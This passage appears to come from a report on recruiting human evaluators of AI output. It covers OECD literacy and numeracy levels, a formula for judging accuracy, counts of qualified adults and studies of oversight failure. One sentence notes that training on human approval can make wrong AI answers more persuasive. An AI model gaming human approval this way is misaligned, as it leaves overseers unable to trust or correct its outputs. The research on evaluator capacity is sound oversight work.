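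This weakens the case for quotas more than the case for representation. Lasting differences between individuals made up about a fifth of the variance in the model of 139,184 ratings, calculated from its published components. People differ a good deal, but mostly in ways that a quota for age or gender would not capture. A recruiter who wants the range of opinion should draw many people at random rather than choose a few to fill categories.

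The two sides also disagree about what representation is for, and data on ratings cannot settle that disagreement. If evaluators provide evidence about public opinion, leaving out a group whose ratings match everyone else's does little damage. If evaluators have authority to decide, members of an excluded group have a complaint even if they would have voted the same way as everyone else.

### Splitting a medical answer into separate questions

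Coyne recommends dividing evaluation into separate dimensions and choosing the role that suits each. To see how this could work, suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a feverish child who weighs 20 kilograms. The chatbot says to give 12.5 millilitres, adds that a fever rarely needs a doctor in the first three days, and tells the parent to stop worrying. (This invented case is not medical advice.) Asking one pool of evaluators whether this is a good answer would mix at least five questions.

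| Question | Whom to ask | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| If the leaflet allows 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, is 12.5 ml right? | People with strong numeracy | Right or wrong |
| Are the dose limit and the three-day advice correct, and is a warning missing? | Pharmacists or children's doctors | Right or wrong, with reasons |
| Would parents measure out the correct amount after reading this? | Parents with a wide range of reading ability | Share who succeed |
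| Does "stop worrying" sound dismissive? | A representative sample of parents | Share who think so |
| Should a chatbot give doses at all, or send parents to a pharmacist? | A representative panel that clinicians have briefed, or the developer itself | A decision |

20 times 15 is 300 milligrams, and 300 divided by 24 is 12.5. A numerate evaluator can confirm this arithmetic without medical training, but only a domain expert can judge whether 15 milligrams was the right starting point.

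Whether parents would measure the correct amount after reading the instructions is a factual question, but requiring evaluators to have high literacy would bias the answer. Evaluators at Level 4 could easily find the instructions clear when many parents at Level 1 or below would not.

The developer might reasonably keep the final decision, since it would be responsible if a child came to harm. If it does, it should not present the policy as the public's choice.

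The developer still has to combine the pharmacists' and parents' answers. A kind tone should not make up for a wrong dose, so one sensible rule is to reject any reply the pharmacists find factually wrong and rank the rest by the parents' ratings. That rule puts safety ahead of tone, which is itself a value judgement. It also saves money, because parents rate only the replies that pass and pharmacists aren't paid to judge tone.

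## Working out how much skill a judging task demands

After dividing the paracetamol answer into separate questions, the recruiter still has to turn "people with strong numeracy" into a required score. The dose calculation needs less numeracy than that phrase suggests. It takes two steps with every number supplied, and the OECD describes adults at numeracy Level 2 as able to carry out multi-step calculations. Someone who scores 300 solves 93% of Level 2 items, so requiring Level 4 would turn away many people who could do the check well. Other judging tasks look like plain reading but demand more skill than most adults have.

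### From a task to a score

No standard method places a judging task on the survey's scale. The steps below are an untested proposal.

1. Write down what a correct verdict requires, before looking at any output.
2. Separate the requirements that take general skill from those that take domain expertise.
3. Compare the general requirements with survey items that the OECD has described, and look for one item that is slightly easier and one that is slightly harder.
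4. Mark every requirement that has no counterpart in the survey, and give it no score.

The list of requirements comes before the outputs because people who start from a fluent answer tend to check only what is in it.

A requirement calls for general skill rather than expertise if a careful outsider could meet it using only the materials supplied. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction when rating how demanding a question is for an AI model. Eleven of its 18 scales cover general abilities such as comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover features that make a task harder without requiring more ability. One of these is volume, because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum. Similarly, an evaluator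 who judges each claim in a summary correctly 90% of the time will judge all of five claims correctly only 59% of the time, if the mistakes are independent.

Recruiters can use the OECD's level descriptions to compare a judging task with survey items. Literacy items get harder as texts become longer and more numerous, as distracting information becomes more prominent, and as the question's wording differs more from the text's. A recruiter can learn little about a task's difficulty from the word "evaluate" in a job description. The easiest evaluating item in the literacy test, at 230, asks how someone could make an online review of a photo app more credible. It is worth having two or three people independently judge a task's level, because success rates fall so steeply from one level to the next.

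Where the survey has no task comparable to the judging task, a recruiter can test evaluators directly on items whose correct verdicts are already known. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a low-effort way to make such items for reports written by AI research agents, by altering a real sentence to make it false. The test-maker then only has to confirm that the change introduced an error.

The scales of Zhou and colleagues also give a rough idea of how rare people with the necessary skill are. By their rules of thumb, between 3 and 10 people in 1,000 would solve an item at level 3, and each further level makes such people ten times rarer. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) estimates from test results how much rarer such people become with each level of each ability. But it relies on a language model to extrapolate from the people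 tested to the whole world, so these figures indicate orders of magnitude at most.

### Four outputs

The table applies the procedure to four kinds of output. The matches with survey items are judgements by comparison, not OECD ratings.

| Output | What a correct verdict requires | Nearest survey items | Outside the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of two conflicting articles | Trace each claim to its source; notice any disagreement that the summary leaves out | Online Learning (325), Desk Cycling (362) | Little, if the topic is an everyday one |
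| Cost comparison from charts | Read the charts, set up the calculation, check the units | Electric Cars (348) | Costs that the charts do not show |
| Code change | Understand the request, read the code, predict what it does in unusual cases | None for the code itself | Programming; knowledge of the existing code |
| Mathematical proof | Follow each inference; confirm that the statement is the intended one | None | Almost everything |

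Suppose two newspapers report on a new bus lane. One gives the council's figure that journeys are now four minutes faster. The other reports that shops have lost customers and objects that the council measured journeys during the school holidays. A model produces the summary "The lane cut journeys by four minutes, but shops lost customers." Both claims have a source, and confirming that resembles Online Learning, in which people decide which of the advantages in an advertisement are supported by an employee's account. But the summary presents a disputed figure as a fact. To notice this, an evaluator has to compare the two articles, as in Desk Cycling. A recruiter should therefore treat this as a Level 4 task, even though checking each claim separately is easier.

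The cost comparison uses the invented figures given earlier for Electric Cars, an extra price of 6,000 euros and savings of 800 euros a year. The model misreads 7.5 years and answers "7 years and 5 months". An evaluator can check this by multiplying back. Savings over 7 years and 5 months come to about 5,933 euros, so the answer is slightly short. But an evaluator who enters 7 years and 5 months as 7.5 makes the same mistake as the model, gets 6,000 euros and approves the answer. The charts also don't show that the buyer needs a home charger. If it costs 1,000 euros, the true answer is 8 years and 9 months, which an evaluator can't discover by checking the arithmetic, however carefully.

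General skill is enough for only a small part of judging the code change. For example, a function might average a product's ratings by dividing their total by their number. It would fail on a new product with no ratings, because it would try to divide by zero. A good reasoner who can't program might think to ask about that case and could run the code to find out. But most faults are visible only to someone who can read the code and knows how the rest of the program uses it. None of the survey's three scales measures this ability, so a high score in adaptive problem solving can't replace a programming test.

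Checking a proof is even less like the survey's tasks, though software can do much of it. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof assistant such as Lean can verify every step. But *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that the software checks the proof against a formal statement, which may itself be wrong. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version says "two odd numbers". Lean would accept a proof of that version, which is trivially true because every even number is 1 plus the odd number before it. A proof assistant checks the steps whoever wrote them, so people who cannot read a long formal proof do not have to trust the AI that wrote it, although the paper argues that they do. They need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, but this still takes a mathematician.

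### When checking is easier than solving

Judging an answer often takes less skill than solving the problem, though the comparison with survey items has so far treated the two as equal. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take an hour, while confirming that no digit repeats in a row, column or box takes a minute or two. In the cost comparison, the evaluator can multiply back instead of converting into months, and if the model's answer includes its working, the evaluator doesn't have to find a method, which is the hardest part.

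In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in 37 AI models on nine sets of questions. They measured how much more often an answer was right once a judging model had accepted it. The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for factual, common-sense and science questions, where judging an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. There is a well-known shortcut for checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), although the paper says there is none: multiply both sides by a random column of numbers and see whether the results agree. Whether an answer is easy to check therefore depends partly on whether the evaluator knows a ready method.

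*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more evidence for the optimistic view. It had three models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. Each model's share of correct verdicts was higher than its share of correct steps. But a model that approved every step would get the same score for checking as for solving, so the gap shows only that each model flagged more wrong steps than correct ones, not that it caught most of its errors.

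There is little evidence on whether people find it easier to check an answer than to produce one. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) reports a pilot with about 22 participants, all of whom believed they could solve a simple problem alone, while 86% felt able to verify the answer. These figures measure confidence in a very small group, but they run against the assumption that people always find checking easier.

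### Errors with nothing to point at

Some errors are hard to find because the output contains no wrong sentence. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture with a short moral scenario, along with a model's step-by-step reasoning and verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. The workers then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

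| Reasoning | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

The false approval rate for missing steps was thus about 61%. Even the 39% flatters the participants, because some people report errors in sound reasoning too. If those who overlooked the gap raised false alarms at the usual 15.5%, only about 28% had really noticed it. With equal numbers of sound and flawed chains, judging accuracy would be 62% for missing steps and 77% for contradictions. (These adjusted figures are calculated from the published rates.)

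Tone also skewed participants' judgments. They reported errors in 50% of chains written in hedged language and 41% of chains with the same content written confidently. When Park and colleagues examined unedited model reasoning, missing steps were also the most common fault, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of chains.

The experiment is a limited guide to staffing. Moral scenarios leave room for disagreement over what counts as necessary, and some participants may have thought a missing step too obvious to mention. The crowd workers also had only one item each and no training. Still, Park and colleagues' explanation should apply to other tasks. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they can notice an omission only if they know what should be there.

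Park and colleagues' results with AI judges suggest a practical reason to write the requirements down first. Under a general instruction to look for errors, a model caught 31% of omissions. With a description of the possible error types, it caught 79%, and its false alarms stayed at 20% of sound chains of reasoning. Told to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90%, but its false alarms rose to 50%. Whether a checklist would help people as much is untested, but the false alarms suggest that evaluators shouldn't be asked only what is missing.

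Other errors are visible but look harmless until the evaluator has worked through the whole problem. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took plans for machine learning experiments from published papers and introduced one flaw into each. A typical plan was 1,050 words long, and the change affected 2% of them. One kind of flaw gave a method an unfair advantage, such as more tuning than its rival received. The sentence describing the tuning isn't wrong in itself, so the evaluator has to work out what the experiment would then show, which is much of the work of designing it.

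The strongest AI models picked the sound plan in both orders of presentation 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they failed, they often chose the flawed plan because it looked more specific or more conventional. Ebadian and colleagues had removed the items that models found easy, so these rates are weak evidence of how well models judge ordinary plans. Their human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the items were valid, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible.

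### A know-or-guess estimate

When no cheap check exists, the survey's success rates give a rough idea of judging accuracy. Suppose an evaluator sees two outputs, exactly one of them right. With probability s, the evaluator can solve the problem and picks the right output. Otherwise the evaluator guesses, and is right half the time:

judging accuracy = s + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 + s) / 2

An adult with the average literacy score of 260 solves about 10% of Level 4 literacy items, a figure interpolated from the OECD's success rates. The formula then gives an accuracy of 55%, barely better than tossing a coin. The same calculation for other scores gives:

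| Proficiency score | Literacy, Level 4 task | Numeracy, Level 4 task |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult (260 in literacy, 263 in numeracy) | 55% | 64% |
| 300 | 63% | 72% |
| 350 | 81% | 83% |
| 400 | 94% | 92% |

These estimates rest on several doubtful assumptions. The formula assumes that judging an answer is as hard as solving the problem. Where checking an answer takes less work than solving the problem, s should be the share of people who can do the check, which is larger. The formula also ignores partial knowledge, although someone who can't solve a problem may still see that one answer is absurd. Both simplifications make the estimates too low. Some survey items are multiple-choice, so a few of the successes counted in s were lucky guesses, which makes the estimates too high. The estimates also assume that the task is as hard as a typical Level 4 item, which is only as certain as the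 comparison used to place it at that level.

When evaluators judge single outputs, their accuracy doesn't show how often they approve wrong ones, which a recruiter needs to know. An evaluator who knows the right verdict 10% of the time, and approves 80% of the time when unsure, would be 55% accurate on an equal mix of right and wrong outputs but would approve 72% of the wrong ones. A more suspicious evaluator with the same knowledge would approve fewer wrong outputs and reject more right ones.

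The weakest assumption is that unsure evaluators are equally likely to pick either output. If g is their chance of picking the right one, accuracy becomes s + (1 − s)g. g can fall below one half when the wrong answer is better written, and training on human approval can make wrong answers more persuasive. An evaluator who can solve 10% of tasks and picks the right output 40% of the time on the rest is accurate 46% of the time, which is worse than chance. The average reader does worse than chance on a Level 4 task if more than about 56% of unsure evaluators pick the wrong output. Someone who can solve more than half of such tasks will still beat chance, because accuracy in this model never falls below s.

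### Judges facing questions they cannot solve

AI judges provide a partial test of the formula. In *Competence, Not Accuracy*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones without an answer key. They assumed that the judge works out its own answer and checks whether the given answer matches. For questions with free-text answers, they derived the same expression for expected accuracy, (1 + s)/2. Expected accuracy is lower for multiple-choice questions, because the judge may choose the same wrong option as the answer it is checking.

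Chen and colleagues' main judge, a Claude Sonnet model, solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics problems, where guessing gives 20%. Under their theory, a judge with that score can rank a right answer above a wrong one at most 54% of the time, and this one did so 49% of the time. On factual questions it solved 57% and ranked answers correctly 74% of the time, against a theoretical limit of 78%. Four judges from other model families showed the same broad pattern. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-flash, ranked answers correctly 76% of the time on graduate-level science and 31% of the time on the mathematics. That 31% is far enough below half to suggest that this judge tended to prefer wrong answers, though Chen and colleagues describe the mathematics results as near random.

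The study is only suggestive about human evaluators. Mathematics was the only subject in which all the judges scored near or below chance, so the result may partly depend on the subject. The judges also had no sources to consult, whereas people at work can look things up, test an answer, or admit that they don't know. People may also make different mistakes from the model they are checking. That would help them catch its errors, since Lu and colleagues found that AI judges accept more wrong answers from models that resemble them.

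The best-known evidence about people comes from GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023 and intended to be hard to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. GPT-4 scored 39%.

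The outsiders' low score is hard to blame on weak general skills. What they lacked was domain expertise, and half an hour of searching did not supply it. Since guessing gives 25%, a score of 34% implies that they knew about 12% of the answers, against 53% for the experts. Put into the formula, these figures give a judging accuracy of 56% for outsiders and 77% for experts. (This conversion is a calculation, not a result from GPQA, whose participants answered questions and did not judge AI outputs.)

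Models have since passed both groups. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* no longer tests new models because scores have reached the ceiling. The experts' 65% is not a fair comparison for Diamond scores, because Diamond contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Romero and colleagues cite about 70% for experts on Diamond.

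An outsider's rejections are less reliable when the model is this accurate. Suppose the model answers 1,000 such questions and gets 40 wrong. An evaluator who knows 12% of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest would reject about 22 of the wrong answers and about 422 of the right ones.

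## Estimating how many people qualify and are available

Recruiters can use the survey to estimate roughly how many adults reach the score they have set for a task. The estimate is in the tens of millions for most requirements, but much smaller and much less certain for very demanding ones. It includes everyone with the skill, though many of them don't read the required language, lack the domain expertise or don't want the work. The estimates below combine OECD figures with stated assumptions and are not the OECD's own.

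### A first count

The survey represents 673 million adults. On average, 12.2% of adults score at numeracy Level 4 and 1.7% at Level 5. If a task requires Level 4 numeracy, like checking the cost comparison for the electric car, 13.9% of adults qualify, or about 94 million people. The same calculation gives about 79 million for literacy and 34 million for adaptive problem solving.

Many of these people would make frequent mistakes, because someone who has only just reached numeracy Level 4 solves about 55% of Level 4 items. A recruiter might want people who solve 90%. The OECD's published success rates stop at a score of 425, where adults solve 89% of these items. If success keeps rising as it does just below 425, solving 90% requires a score of about 430, which is 167 points, or 2.9 standard deviations, above the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 0.2% of people score higher than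 that, which shrinks the pool from 94 million to 1.3 million.

| Domain | Score needed to solve 90% of Level 4 items | Share above it on a bell curve | Adults | Adults after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 408 | 0.36% | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Numeracy | 430 | 0.20% | 1.3 million | 0.9 million |
| Adaptive problem solving | 438 | 0.004% | 24,000 | – |

The bell curve overstates the share of adults at Level 5 (in numeracy, it predicts 2.6%, but the observed share is 1.7%), so the last column reduces the literacy and numeracy counts proportionally. This correction isn't possible for adaptive problem solving, which has no Level 5. The curve may well overstate the share scoring above 430 by a larger proportion than the share above 376, where Level 5 begins, in which case even the corrected counts are too high.

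Few recruiters need a standard this strict. By the know-or-guess estimate, an evaluator who can solve 80% of the problems picks the right one of two outputs 90% of the time. Solving 80% of Level 4 numeracy items takes a score of about 388. After the same correction, roughly 7 million adults reach that score, eight times as many as meet the stricter standard.

### How far off the count could be

The strict counts are sensitive to the cut-off. The bell curve gives 2.3 million adults if the true numeracy score for 90% success is 420, but fewer than 800,000 if it is 440. The counts also depend on the estimated average. Reweighting moved countries' averages by up to four points, and if the true average were four points higher than estimated, the strict counts would rise by about a quarter.

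These figures are based on very few test-takers. If 0.2% of adults score above 430 in numeracy, only about 320 of the 160,000 participants across 31 countries would do so. The test also had few items hard enough to tell them apart from people slightly below them.

The estimate for adaptive problem solving is the least reliable. Its cut-off is 13 points above the highest score with a published success rate, and four standard deviations above the mean, where no survey of this size could check the shape of the score distribution. The cut-off is so high because success on Level 4 problem-solving items rises slowly with proficiency. A recruiter can conclude that very few adults solve such problems nine times in ten, but the estimate of 24,000 is too uncertain to plan around.

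The count for Level 4 and above is reliable by comparison. It uses shares that the survey estimated directly, so it doesn't depend on a bell curve.

### Counting people instead of countries

The OECD average is the unweighted mean of the national estimates, according to a report on the survey by INAPP, an Italian public research institute. Estonia therefore counts as much as the United States. An estimate of how many people qualify should weight each country's share by its population.

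Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, lists the rounded share of adults at each proficiency level in all 31 countries and economies, and the OECD's *Percentage of adults who performed at each proficiency level in literacy* gives the literacy shares to one decimal place. Weighting these shares requires each country's population aged 16 to 65, for which this calculation uses rounded approximations, such as 216 million for the United States and 74 million for Japan. The approximations for all the countries and economies add up to 680 million, about 1% more than the OECD's total.

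| At Level 4 or above | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 11.7%, or 79 million | 12.3%, or 83 million |
| Numeracy | 13.9%, or 94 million | 13.2%, or 89 million |
| Adaptive problem solving | 5.0%, or 34 million | 5.4%, or 36 million |

The totals barely change, mostly by chance. The United States has nearly a third of the combined population and is close to the average in all three domains. Japan, where 24% of adults reach Level 4 or 5 in numeracy, offsets the low shares in Italy, Korea, Poland and Spain, where 4% to 6% do.

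About half of the 89 million highly numerate adults live in the United States or Japan. In Finland, 31% of adults are highly numerate, but that is only about a million people. Shares also vary a good deal within countries. INAPP found that 9.3% of adults in north-western Italy are at numeracy Level 4 or 5, compared with 2.1% in the south.

The total leaves out most of the world, including India, China and the Philippines. It also leaves out everyone over 65, including many retired professionals who might have the expertise and the time.

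### Requiring two skills at once

Checking a written summary of a company's accounts requires both literacy and numeracy. The survey's published tables give the share of adults who reach Level 4 in each domain, but not the share who reach it in both.

The two shares limit how many adults can be strong in both skills. The maximum is 11.7%, or 79 million, if every strong reader is also strong with numbers. The minimum is zero, because the two groups together make up only about a quarter of the population and so might not overlap. If the skills were unrelated, multiplying the shares would give the right figure, 1.6%, or 11 million. Also requiring strong adaptive problem solving lowers the maximum to 5.0%, or 34 million, because only 5.0% of adults are that strong at it.

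Literacy and numeracy are clearly related. The OECD's *Tables of results for countries and economies* gives their overlap only for low performers, meaning adults at Level 1 or below. In Chile, 53% of adults are low performers in literacy, 56% in numeracy and 48% in both. In Japan, the figures are 10%, 10% and 8%. If the skills were unrelated, only about 30% of adults in Chile and 1% of adults in Japan would be low performers in both.

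A similar overlap appears across the participating countries. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, said in a presentation of the results that one in three adults is a low performer in literacy, numeracy or both. Since 26% are low performers in literacy and 25% in numeracy, roughly 18% must be low performers in both.

The overlap between high literacy and high numeracy may be smaller at the top, because a poor command of the test language lowers a person's scores in both domains and nothing comparable raises both. The OECD publishes a correlation of 0.881 between literacy and numeracy, but it compares the averages of whole countries, so it is weak evidence about whether the same individuals are good at both.

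If individuals' literacy and numeracy scores have a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 and follow a two-dimensional bell curve, then roughly 7.5% to 9% of adults, or 50 to 60 million people, reach Level 4 in both domains. Requiring both skills excludes a quarter to a third of the strong readers. The proportion excluded is larger at the strict standard of 90% success, where adding the literacy requirement cuts the uncorrected numeracy pool from 1.3 million to between 500,000 and 800,000. The OECD's *Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* describes adaptive problem solving as only moderately correlated with the other two domains, so requiring it as well would probably exclude many more people.

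Anyone with the survey's individual records could replace this guess with an estimate. The records hold ten plausible values for each person in each domain. An analyst would find the weighted share of people above both cut-offs in each of the ten sets of values, then average the ten shares. Averaging each person's values first would undercount high scorers, because it pulls extreme scores towards the middle. A count for all three domains would be less reliable than a count for two, since the OECD tested nobody in more than two.

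### From qualified to available

A high literacy score is direct evidence of reading skill only in the language of the test, so the counts first have to be filtered by language. The United States, England, Ireland, New Zealand and Singapore tested in English, and Canada tested in English and French. By the population-weighted calculation, these six have about 38 million adults at literacy Level 4 or above, a little under half of the total. Many people elsewhere read English very well, but the survey doesn't measure how many.

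Far fewer people qualify in small languages. Lithuania has about 1.85 million adults of survey age, of whom 2.2%, or roughly 40,000, reach Level 4 or 5 in literacy. Only 0.1%, or about 1,900 people, reach Level 5, and that estimate rests on about six of the survey's 6,186 Lithuanian participants. If scores follow a bell curve with Lithuania's low average and narrow spread, no more than about 140 people score above 408, the score for solving 90% of Level 4 items. A developer who wanted evaluators of that standard for difficult Lithuanian texts would have to recruit most of them.

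Domain expertise needs a separate count, preferably from a professional register. Suppose the task is to check the drug doses in a chatbot's replies, and the roughly 330,000 pharmacists working in the United States are qualified to do it. It would be wrong to estimate how many of them have Level 4 numeracy by multiplying that number by 13.9%, the share for all adults. A much larger share of pharmacists should reach that level, because they had to pass mathematics and science courses to enter the profession. General skill and expertise overlap, as literacy and numeracy do, so a recruiter who treats them as independent will underestimate the pool.

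Willingness and available hours then shrink the pool a great deal. If 2% of the pharmacists are willing to do evaluation work for five hours a week, 45 weeks a year, 6,600 people could supply about 1.5 million hours a year. If only 0.5% are willing, 1,650 people could supply about 370,000 hours. Both percentages are invented. The estimate depends almost entirely on the share who are willing, and neither the survey nor a professional register measures it.

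### What expert evaluators earn

Willingness to evaluate AI depends partly on pay, which also gives some indication of how scarce evaluators are. *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper (Esposito and Zhang, May 2026), uses records from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. The records cover more than 1,000 people with credentials in law, medicine, engineering or finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on micro1's platform than they reported earning in their main jobs.

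The pay premium varied widely around the average. The quarter of workers with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more than in their main jobs, while people on routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. The gap was still large after a further adjustment for how long tasks took. In law, the extra pay went mainly to interpreting statutes and handling cases without a clear precedent, and in medicine to unusual presentations of disease.

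Esposito and Zhang take this as a sign that the best evaluators are scarce. However, the data come from the recruitment firm itself, and other explanations also fit them. Professionals who would earn less on the platform than in their main job had little reason to join, so the people in the records are those for whom it paid well. Main-job pay is also self-reported. Main jobs often include paid holidays and a pension, which could be worth as much as the average premium, while platform work usually includes neither and may end at any time.

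A premium of up to 50% suggests that developers can currently find most of the experts they want by paying moderately more than a professional's normal pay. If expert evaluators were very scarce, developers would probably have to offer several times that amount.

This could change, for a reason Esposito and Zhang give in their model of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI). A question distinguishes between leading models only if its difficulty is close to what they can do, because they all get much easier questions right and much harder ones wrong. As models improve, benchmark makers therefore need harder questions and more highly skilled people to write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of such questions rises more and more steeply as they get harder. They call the few people able to write them the "evaluative 1%", but don't count them.

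The survey's distribution gives that assumption some support. On the bell curve, raising the required numeracy score from 430 to 455 cuts the pool from 1.3 million to about 310,000, and each further 25-point increase removes a larger proportion. But writing a hard question also requires knowing how AI models fail, and fewer people know this than can judge an answer. A shortage of question writers therefore does not necessarily mean a shortage of evaluators in general.

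### Setting supply against demand

Suppose a developer wants human feedback on one million pairs of outputs, with three evaluators judging each pair and each judgement taking ten minutes. The work would take 500,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 280 people at 1,800 hours each. It would take about 13,000 people if each worked one 38-hour week, or 62,500 if each worked one eight-hour day.

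At numeracy Level 4, enough people qualify to meet any of these needs, since even 62,500 people are fewer than one in a thousand of those who qualify. At the strict standard, the corrected pool is 0.9 million people, or 0.13% of adults. The developer would need about one in 3,200 of them if they worked full time, but one in 14 if each worked for one day. The pool is therefore ample for a permanent team but much too small for casual work. Adaptive problem solving is the only skill for which the developer would need more than half of the pool even if each person worked for a week, assuming the strict count is roughly right.

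A large developer could probably afford three million judgements. At Lambert's prices of $1 to more than $10 each, they would cost from $3 million to more than $30 million.

Experts run short sooner. If all the pairs concerned medicines, the 500,000 hours would use up a third of the time the pharmacists could supply at the higher rate of willingness, and more than all of it at the lower rate. Several developers would also compete for the same people. Developers can ease the shortage by sending experts only the items that need them, which can save far more hours than recruiting can add.

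The estimate is quite different when people supervise AI in everyday use. Suppose 100 million workers each produce one piece of AI-assisted work a day that needs a ten-minute check at numeracy Level 4. The checks would take nearly 17 million hours a day, which would occupy about 2.1 million people full-time. The surveyed countries have over 40 times that many adults at Level 4 or above, but fewer than half the number needed would solve such items nine times in ten. By that stricter standard, too few adults would have the general skill required, even if everyone who qualified checked AI work full-time.

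Long before that point, workplaces that need checks done can lack people skilled enough to do them. In an office of ten adults chosen at random, the chance that nobody reached numeracy Level 4 would be 22% on the OECD average, 2% in Finland and 82% in Chile. Real offices do better, because office workers tend to be more numerate than other adults. But at the strict standard, the chance that nobody in a random group of ten qualified would be about 99%. An employer could send difficult checks to specialists elsewhere, as hospitals do with some scans, provided someone in the office recognises which checks are difficult.

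## Whether test scores and credentials predict good judgement of AI output

The counts of qualified adults depend on the assumption that people who do well on a general skills test also judge AI output well. Nobody appears to have checked this with the survey's own test, but researchers have compared other measures of ability with success at related tasks, such as recognising AI-written text or rejecting a chatbot's wrong answer. General ability helps with several of these tasks, though the only correlation that can be calculated is modest. On another task, which matters for oversight, a group of graduates did hardly better than guessing.

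### Where general ability helps

*Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* (Chein, Martinez and Barone, 2024) tested whether 187 Americans aged 18 to 34 could tell if a person or ChatGPT had written each of 96 short news texts. They were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also solved pattern puzzles that measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. People who solved more puzzles tended to be better at telling the texts apart. The paper reports this relationship as a slope, which converts to a correlation of about 0.30 based on the published spreads of both scores (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

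A standard formula shows what such a correlation is worth to a recruiter:

gain in judging accuracy = r × s × z

Here r is the correlation between the test and judging accuracy, s is the standard deviation of judging accuracy, and z is how far above average the chosen people score on the test, in standard deviations. In this study s was about 9 percentage points. Hiring the top tenth of test-takers makes z about 1.75, so the gain is about 5 points, and the evaluators would be right 62% of the time instead of 57%. This estimate is calculated from the published figures and assumes that scores are normally distributed. The tenth of participants who did best at the judging task itself were right more than 70% of the time, though luck accounts for some of that.

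The true correlation could be higher, because a test with only nine puzzles measures ability imprecisely, or lower, because tired or careless people do badly on both tasks. Chein and colleagues also gave participants a flanker test, in which people press a key to show which way the middle arrow in a row points. People who made fewer mistakes on it were better at picking out human-written comments, but the test's measure of resistance to distraction did not predict how well they did this. This suggests that attentiveness explains part of the correlation.

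Rejecting a wrong answer is closer to an evaluator's job than guessing who wrote a text. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using questions adapted from a test in which the obvious answer is wrong. For example, a lamp and a bulb cost 22 euros together, and the lamp costs 20 euros more than the bulb. The bulb seems to cost 2 euros but costs 1. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, people without the chatbot were right about 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 71% when the chatbot was right and fell to about 31% when it was wrong.

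People with higher fluid intelligence, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who trust AI less were better at resisting the AI's wrong answers. A recruiter's skill test would pick up only fluid intelligence, because it measures what people can do when they try. Whether they bother to check a plausible answer depends partly on habit and trust.

Numeracy should help most when the output contains a numerical argument. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people have a disease, and a test is positive for 9 of them and for 89 healthy people. If a chatbot tells someone who tests positive that they are 90% likely to be ill, the chatbot is badly wrong, because only 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, a review of research on problems like this one, finds that numeracy reliably predicts who solves them. In one study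 it covers, people with low numeracy succeeded only when both the wording and the numbers were as clear as possible. The studies didn't test how well people judge AI output, but an evaluator who can't do the calculation has little chance of noticing the chatbot's mistake.

### Assigning crowd workers by cognitive tests

*CrowdCog* (Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues, 2020) used test scores to assign tasks in an experiment with 574 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some workers took short tests of attention, memory and mental flexibility, and the system gave them a task only if it predicted that they would be more than 50% accurate. Others chose their own tasks, either without any screening or after qualifying with at least 1,000 completed jobs and a 95% approval rate.

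| Task | Accuracy with no selection | Selected by cognitive tests | Selected by past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is positive or negative | 58% | 83% | 82% |
| Counting infected blood cells in an image | 58% | 73% | 72% |
| Identifying objects in paintings | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Transcribing old handwriting | 70% | 70% | 85% |

Selecting people by their scores on the cognitive tests produced large gains on three tasks and almost none on transcription. Selecting them by past record did about as well on those three tasks and much better on transcription, without any testing. But the tests also work for newcomers, who have no record.

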